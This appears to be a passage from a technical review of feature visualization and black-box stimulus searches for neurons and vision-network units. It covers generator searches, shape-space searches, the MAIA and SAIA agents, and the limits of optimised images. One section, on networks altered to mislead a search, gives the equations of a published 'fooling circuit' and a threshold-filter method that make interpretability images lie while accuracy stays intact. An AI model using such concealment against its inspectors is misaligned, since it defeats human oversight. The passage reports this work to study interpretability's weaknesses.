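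To test this, they estimated which parts of the images mattered. They used AlexNet's features at each position in a 13-by-13 grid to predict the site's responses, and mapped how well each prediction worked. The maps from the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 when they came from the same site and 0.004 when they came from different sites. The images had a similarity of 0.414 for the same site and 0.397 for different sites, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Wang and Ponce found the same pattern in network units. Images from the same site therefore share features on average, but so weakly that any one pair may have little in common.

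A second generator is therefore a useful check. If Wang and Ponce had used only BigGAN, the result for that site would have looked like a preference for birds, and with only DeePSiM they would not have found that the site also responds strongly to a realistic animal.

### Shapes whose parts have names

Neither generator's numbers have obvious meanings, so someone has to interpret the final picture. In *Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision*, Srinath, Emonds and colleagues (2021) avoided this difficulty by searching a space of smooth objects built from two to four limbs, each with a length, direction, curvature and width. Each mutation added, removed or replaced a limb, changed one of these properties, or moved, resized or rotated the whole object.

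They first used the search on neurons in V4, which researchers had long studied with flat patterns. Two populations evolved separately for each neuron. The program also redrew the most effective solid objects as flat silhouettes, so that Srinath and colleagues could compare the two versions with a solid preference index:

SP = (S − F) / max(S, F),

where S is the summed response to the solid versions and F the summed response to the flat ones. The index runs from −1 for a neuron that responds only to flat shapes to 1 for one that responds only to solid shapes. One example neuron scored 0.568, so its responses to solid shapes were about 2.3 times as strong. Of 143 neurons, 94 had an index above zero.

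Because the axes have names, the search can produce a description as well as a picture. Srinath and colleagues listed the shafts, ends and junctions in each object and weighted their properties by the neuron's responses. They then multiplied the weights from the two populations of objects. If "thin shaft pointing left" has a weight of 0.8 in one population and 0.5 in the other, the product is 0.4. If either weight is zero, the product is zero, so only features that emerged in both populations remain. The example neuron preferred a straight shaft with a bulbous end that pointed to the lower left.

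They ran nearly the same search on AlexNet's third convolutional layer, whose units' responses to the evolved shapes had correlated best with those of the V4 neurons. They showed each unit 800 solid shapes over 20 generations, in whichever of seven colours had activated it most in a preliminary test. Of the layer's 384 units, 376 responded to enough shapes for analysis. Their average solid preference was 0.15, and the distribution looked much like the one in V4. One unit responded to thin hooks near the top right of an object, but only weakly to flat versions.

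The design of the search may exaggerate this preference. The program evolved only solid shapes and made flat versions of the best ones. Suppose three shapes produce activations of 9, 6 and 3 in a unit when solid, and 3, 6 and 9 when flat. The unit has no preference overall, but a search guided by the solid versions selects the first shape, which gives an index of 0.67.

Srinath and colleagues reply that most V4 neurons responded similarly to the solid and flat versions of a shape, so a search on one should also find good examples of the other. An imaging experiment with a fixed set of matched shapes also produced a similar spread of preferences. They showed too that the preference in V4 survived changes in contrast and the use of random-dot images, which convey depth only through the difference between the two eyes' views. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization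 towards semantic tasks* adds independent support, since features from networks trained on three-dimensional tasks predicted V4 responses well.

None of these checks applies to the AlexNet units. A unit that prefers gradual shading inside an outline would also have a positive index, even if it did not represent depth.

*'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* tested AlexNet with simple shapes chosen in advance and found many units, mainly in the middle and deeper layers, whose responses fitted a model of tuning to the curvature of an outline. Both accounts may be correct, because a solid object also has an outline. But a study can describe a unit only in terms of the features it varies, whether outlines or limbs. Srinath's program could not draw fur, a multicoloured pattern or a cluttered scene. For a unit that prefers one of these, the search would still have returned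 the best arrangement of limbs it could find.

### Test images described in words

A language model can also use a unit's responses to choose the next test images, which it describes in words. MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent (2024), receives a question about a unit and writes short programs to investigate it. It can look up the photographs that activate the unit most, generate new pictures from a written description, edit existing ones and read the activations. To test whether a unit responds to bow ties, for example, it can compare the unit's activations for a bow tie on a child and one on a dog.

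The agent tests a hypothesis and stops when it is confident of a description, even if much stronger images exist, whereas the generator searches optimise a vector. It also needs far fewer images. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA-style agent to label visual units, asks it to test one to three prompts or edits at a time and makes it conclude after 25 rounds. At that pace it would test at most about 75 new images, compared with 3,000 to 10,000 in the generator searches.

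The agent can make changes that would be difficult in a generator's code space, such as replacing only the background. However, it can test only the features it proposes. Most of the level sets that Wang and Ponce examined involved changes with no obvious name, which an agent is unlikely to propose. The text-to-image model must also be able to draw what the agent describes.

MAIA's descriptions were scored by how well they predicted a unit's activations for new images. For each description, a separate language model wrote prompts for seven images that should activate the unit and seven that should barely affect it. These prompts were pooled with those written for two rival descriptions, one from a person and one from MILAN, a program that labels a unit from the photographs that activate it most. Another language model then chose the seven prompts that best fitted each description and the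 seven that fitted it least. If a description is good, images from the first group should activate the unit strongly and images from the second should activate it weakly. On units from three networks, MAIA did better than MILAN and often about as well as human experts who used the same tools.

A description can pass this test and still be wrong. Suppose a unit responds to anything red and the agent calls it a tomato detector. Pictures of tomatoes will activate it, and pictures of buses and green fields mostly won't. The error would show up in the score only if the comparison pictures included other red things or green tomatoes. MAIA's developers also found that it needed human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from too few images.

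MAIA's reliability depends on the language model behind it. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which compared methods of describing units, ran MAIA with the newer model GPT-4o. On the first attempt, MAIA gave no description for about 10 units in a ResNet-50 and 20 in a vision transformer. Several smaller open models worked badly because they failed to write working code or lost track of the images. *AnyBottle* has since used a shortened set of instructions meant for models that run locally.

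Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, made scoring the explanation part of the loop. Their agent, SAIA, studies the final score of a whole classifier or detector instead of a hidden unit. Once SAIA has an explanation, a second language model writes prompts for two sets of pictures. Both sets contain the target object, but only one contains the attribute SAIA identified as important. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, SAIA revises its explanation and runs more experiments. In one case, it first concluded that a model detected teddy bears in educational settings, then found that the highest scores came from pictures of children interacting with the bear. SAIA is limited to ten rounds, and most runs stop after two to four.

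This is a stricter test than MAIA's because it changes the attribute but keeps the object the same, so in the tomato example it would compare red tomatoes with green ones. To test SAIA against known answers, Li and colleagues also built 130 artificial models. Each detects an object but gives a lower score when a chosen attribute, such as a beach behind a bird, is missing. SAIA's explanations improved with further rounds of reflection and were better than those of agents without reflection. On existing models, SAIA found that CLIP's image encoder uses classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. But Li and colleagues specified every hidden attribute in the benchmark in words, so the benchmark doesn't test SAIA on features that have no name.

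## Why a search can miss strong stimuli, and why a peak can mislead

A search can only find images that its encoding can produce. Even in a suitable image space, it can miss strong stimuli because of how the unit's activation varies across that space. When it does reach a high peak in activation, the image there may provide little information about how the unit responds to ordinary pictures.

### Flat regions

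A search gets no guidance from a first batch in which every image scores 0. The probability of such a batch depends on the fraction of possible starting images that activate the unit. For a batch of 40, the probability is practically zero if half of possible starting images activate the unit, 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.67 if one in 100 does, and 0.96 if one in 1,000 does.

The search can continue by breaking ties at random, so its centre drifts, as in Wang and Ponce's noise-driven searches, until a candidate happens to activate the unit. If each of 3,000 images independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of activating the unit, about 5 per cent of searches will find no image that does. Even a successful search may use much of its image budget before differences in response can guide it.

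On an artificial network, the simplest remedy is to read the unit's value before rectification. For the two-pixel unit with weights 0.6 and 0.8, the images (−1, 0) and (0, −1) both score 0, but their summed inputs are −0.6 and −0.8. The first is closer to activating the unit, so the search can rank the two images, still without gradients. This doesn't help if all the units that feed the target are silent too, because the summed input is then the same for every image. Spike recordings also provide no equivalent value for a silent neuron.

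The experimenter can also change the starting images, for example by choosing the best of 1,000 noise patterns, as Tsai and Cox did, or by using photographs. Another option is to score a filter by its average activation over all positions, so a pattern that misses the central unit can still raise the score. The result then describes the filter rather than one unit.

### Narrow peaks

The thresholded linear unit max(0, w · x − 0.5)/0.5 responds only to images within 60 degrees of its preferred pattern w. On an ordinary globe, a cap reaching 60 degrees from the pole covers a quarter of the surface. In n dimensions, the ring at angle φ from the pole has a size proportional to sinⁿ⁻²φ, so almost the whole surface lies close to 90 degrees. For large n, the share of the sphere inside the cap is approximately

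share ≈ 2 · (sin 60°)ⁿ⁻¹ / √(2πn).

| Search space | Dimensions | Share within 60 degrees |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patch of 11 by 11 pixels | 121 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Patch of 21 by 21 pixels | 441 | 1 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| DeePSiM's code | 4,096 | 2 × 10⁻²⁵⁸ |

If all 12,100 images that Tsai and Cox allowed for a one-level unit had been random patterns, the chance of even one landing in this cap would have been about 3 in 100,000. In the two larger spaces, no feasible number of random patterns would help. Even the closest of 1,000 random patterns typically lies about 81 degrees from a given direction in 441 dimensions.

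Searches still succeed on most units, so either the units' slopes must reach far beyond 60 degrees or their responses must depend on far fewer directions than the space contains. If only ten directions affect a unit, its response depends only on the mix of those ten in an image, and about 6 per cent of random images have a mix within 60 degrees of the preferred one. That mix may be faint, because most of the image's energy lies in other directions, but the search can still rank the candidates by the unit's responses if the unit doesn't have a high threshold.

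These successes can't show how many narrow peaks exist, because a search finds only the peaks whose slopes it reaches. If a unit has one broad peak and a taller, narrow one surrounded by flat ground, the search may never test an image that reveals the narrow peak. Gradient ascent would have the same problem.

### Several peaks

A search can also miss a high peak because most starts lead to another peak. If 5 per cent of random starts lead to the highest peak, the probability of missing it is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 with ten restarts and 0.36 with 20. A 95 per cent chance of finding it takes 59 restarts, or 590,000 images at XDream's 10,000 per search.

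Agreement between runs is weak evidence for a single peak. Even if other peaks attract a quarter of all starts, ten independent searches would all miss them with probability 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06. Some of those peaks could be higher, because the share of starts that a peak attracts doesn't depend only on its height. Repeated searches also usually share a generator, an algorithm and a way of choosing starts. If no start chosen that way leads to a peak, more restarts won't find it.

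Runs can also reach similar activations with different images, as Xiao and Kreiman found with ten random starts. Tsai and Cox found missed optima, and Wang and Ponce found evidence for isolated peaks in high layers, so such images may sometimes lie on separate peaks.

### Searching for different strong images

An experimenter can steer searches toward different images rather than rely on chance. In their 2016 work on multifaceted feature visualization, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune sorted the photographs for a unit into clusters and started a gradient search from the average of each cluster. For example, a unit that detects grocery stores has to respond to both shopfronts and rows of produce, and searches from separate starting points can produce an image of each. The method can only start from the kinds of picture in the photograph collection.

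In 2018, Santiago Cadena and colleagues optimised a batch of images together, rewarding both strong activation and differences between the images. They found that some early units in the network VGG-19 responded almost equally strongly to their preferred stripes in any position.

Both methods used gradients, but a black-box search could use the same ideas. The program can compute the similarity s between a candidate x and an earlier result x₁ without consulting the unit, and then rank candidates by

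f(x) − λ · s(x, x₁).

The choice of λ decides how much activation the search will give up for variety.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, automated this choice for gradient-based images. Their program stops optimising based on the relative activation reached and sets the strength of the diversity term by binary search. Stretch-and-Squeeze (2025) avoids the weight by ranking candidates on two objectives.

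A varied set of images doesn't show that a unit has several peaks. The diversity term rewards changes that don't affect the unit's response, such as a different background, so all the images may lie on one ridge. To find out, the experimenter also has to test intermediate images.

### Networks altered to mislead a search

An optimised image can drive a unit far beyond its normal range. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), gradient ascent on a model of human brain responses produced an image that drove the model's face area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face. According to the paper, this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

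Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed how large the gap between optimised images and normal behaviour can be. They altered a network so that a unit responded to photographs of feathers, while optimisation for the same unit produced a picture of a doughnut. Their "fooling circuit" combines the activations of an existing feather unit F and an existing doughnut unit D. A small added classifier, E, returns 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from an optimisation run. With a large constant k, the circuit computes

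B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C.

Suppose D = 12, F = 30 and k = 100. For a photograph, B is 0 and C is 30, so the new unit A has the same output as the feather unit. For an image from an optimisation run, B is 12 and C is 0, so A has the same output as the doughnut unit. A search for images that maximise A therefore ends up maximising the doughnut unit's output.

The classifier learned from about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images taken from different stages of optimisation. It classified 99.49 per cent of new images correctly. When Geirhos and colleagues gave every output unit of Inception-V1 such a circuit, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. They could swap the optimised images of different units or make the optimisation produce the *Mona Lisa*.

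A second method, which needs no classifier, adds a filter with a threshold just high enough to keep it inactive for every training photograph. Optimised images usually activate a unit much more strongly than photographs do, so they cross the threshold and the added filter dominates the result. In one layer of a ResNet-50, all 512 units gave nearly identical optimised images, while the network's accuracy stayed the same. Starting the optimisation from a photograph instead of noise did not prevent this.

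The method also worked on a robust ResNet-50, but some photographs activated its units slightly more than the optimised images did. Geirhos and colleagues therefore had to lower the threshold, and accuracy fell by 0.14 percentage points.

All these demonstrations used gradient ascent, but the same reasoning applies to black-box search. Geirhos and colleagues prove that a fooling circuit can exist for any search algorithm, provided that the images the search visits never overlap with natural ones. On those images, A and D return the same numbers, and a black-box search uses only those numbers. The circuit's classifier would have to tell the generator's images from natural ones, which should be easier for DeePSiM than for BigGAN, whose images look more like photographs.

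The threshold method should carry over too, since XDream's images often activate units more strongly than any photograph in ImageNet. A search that stopped at the level of the best photographs might avoid the misleading peak, but someone who expected this could lower the threshold. Both tricks require someone to alter the network, and they show only that a misleading peak is possible.

### Ordinary networks

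Geirhos and colleagues looked for a similar problem in an unaltered Inception-V1 by comparing the activations that different images produce in each layer. If an optimised image for a cat unit shows what the unit detects in photographs, it should activate many of the same earlier units as photographs of cats. They scaled the similarity scores so that photographs of the same class averaged 1 and photographs of different classes averaged 0.

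The optimised images' similarity scores stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain this, because photographs from a collection with no ImageNet classes were still processed more like others of their class in most layers.

A low score in an early layer is unsurprising because an optimised image can have unusual colours and textures. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but argue that the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects, should show more agreement. They tested ten classes in one network with one gradient-based method. Images from a generator that learned from photographs might score higher, and researchers could run the same check on them using only activations. Even a high score wouldn't prove that the image shows what the unit detects. If cows always appear on grass, a unit that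 detects grass could have a convincing optimised image of a cow on grass.

### What the highest point implies about the rest

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how well someone could predict a function f on other images from its lowest and highest values and the images that produce them. Guessing the midpoint of the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that for neural networks in general, no rule that uses only these four facts can guarantee a smaller error.

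Two functions of a single pixel x between 0 and 1 show why:

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

f₂(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x).

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 the first returns 0 and the second returns 1. We therefore can't tell from the extremes whether the response to the image at x = 0.5 is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

Even for a linear unit, how much a peak reveals depends partly on which images the search can use. If each pixel has a fixed range, the best image reveals only the signs of the weights. For example, the units 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ both have their maximum at (1, 1) and their minimum at (0, 0), but they return 0.9 and 0.5 for the image (1, 0). If the experimenter fixes the total energy instead, as Tsai and Cox did, the best image is proportional to the weights and identifies a linear unit completely.

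These limits apply fully to black-box search, because the proofs don't depend on how someone found the maximum. But a search also records the unit's responses to thousands of images that drive it less strongly, and these can rule out many of the functions that have the same peak. The theorems also concern the worst case, so they don't show how often training produces a unit whose optimised image misleads. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open.

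### Whether optimised images help people predict activations

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could use reference images to predict what activates a filter in Inception-V1. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the filter and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either photographs or images generated by a popular gradient-based method. Activation was measured as the filter's average output over all positions.

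In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82 per cent of the time with optimised images and 92 per cent with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the chance level of 50 per cent. They also answered faster and more confidently with photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the corresponding figures were 72 per cent with optimised images and 91 per cent with photographs. Experts did no better than lay participants, and choosing filters whose optimised images looked especially clear made no significant difference.

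The task may seem to favour photographs, because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are mainly meant to help us understand how units respond to natural images. That is a fair answer for a classifier, but it is less relevant to an experimenter who wants the strongest possible stimulus, or who wants to know how a unit responds to images that no collection contains.

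Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued in *Feature Visualization* (2017) that optimising images separates what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies the cause. Photographs of dogs' eyes usually show the rest of the face, so they don't reveal whether the unit is responding to the eye or the face, but an optimised image might contain only the eye.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim with two versions of a photograph, each partly covered by a square. One version hid the area that mattered most to the unit's activation, and the other hid the area that mattered least. Participants had to choose the version that activated the unit more. They were right 67 or 68 per cent of the time with optimised images for reference, 66 to 67 per cent with other kinds of reference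 image, and 60 per cent without reference images. Always choosing the version that left the main object visible would have scored about 63 per cent.

Optimised images helped a little, but they didn't give the special advantage that the causal argument predicts. The test used squares of one size, which can't always cover an eye without also covering part of the face around it, so a finer intervention might reveal a difference.

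The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues extended the first task to nine networks. Photographs were more helpful than optimised images in all seven networks with both kinds of image. Adversarial training made the optimised images for a ResNet-50 more helpful, but photographs were still better.

For two networks, the researchers then made the task slightly harder by taking the strongly activating test image from around the 99th percentile of the unit's responses instead of the very top. Accuracy fell almost to chance with optimised images and also dropped sharply with photographs. People evidently learn little from an image at the peak about weaker responses, even those stronger than about 99 per cent of the rest.

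None of these experiments included images from a black-box search, so their results may not hold for DeePSiM's images, which look different. Whichever generator is used, it is still useful to study the search's images alongside the photographs that activate a unit most strongly. Anyone who can run a black-box search on a network can also find those photographs, because ranking them requires only activations.

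### Better optimised images

Some defenders reply that the older images are at fault, not optimisation itself. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) found that standard optimisation puts far too much energy into fine detail when applied to modern networks. Its method, MACO, describes an image as a sum of striped gratings, fixes each grating's strength at its average in photographs, and adjusts only the gratings' positions.

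In a version of the covering task with 174 participants, MACO's images helped people choose correctly. Images from the older method gave no significant improvement over no images. The experiment didn't include photographs as reference images, so it doesn't test the finding that photographs help more. The paper acknowledges that criticism and recommends using optimised images alongside other methods.

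MACO also shows that images that produce stronger activation are not necessarily more natural. When the researchers removed the random cropping and noise used during optimisation, the average activation rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images looked less like photographs of their class. Judging a search by activation alone would favour these less natural images.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of reference photographs chosen for the unit, instead of maximising the unit's activation. For each channel, the method sorts both sets of activations and compares them rank by rank. If a feature appears once in the reference, the sorted values might be 9, 1, 0 and 0. An image that repeats the feature might give 9, 9, 8 and 0, and the method would penalise the two extra high values. For hidden units, it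 also weights the activations by their relevance to the target unit, so that it doesn't copy a background that happens to appear in the same photographs.

Participants in a 58-person study rated these images above MACO's, and their descriptions came closer to the correct class. But VITAL needs gradients, and its reference photographs largely determine what it can show. It readably summarizes how a unit responds to known pictures, whereas a search for the strongest stimulus can reveal a preference for something the photographs don't contain.

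Görgün and colleagues also object to image generators because it is unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which from the generator. This objection applies to XDream. Checking the result with a second generator answers it only in part, because both generators may add the same features.
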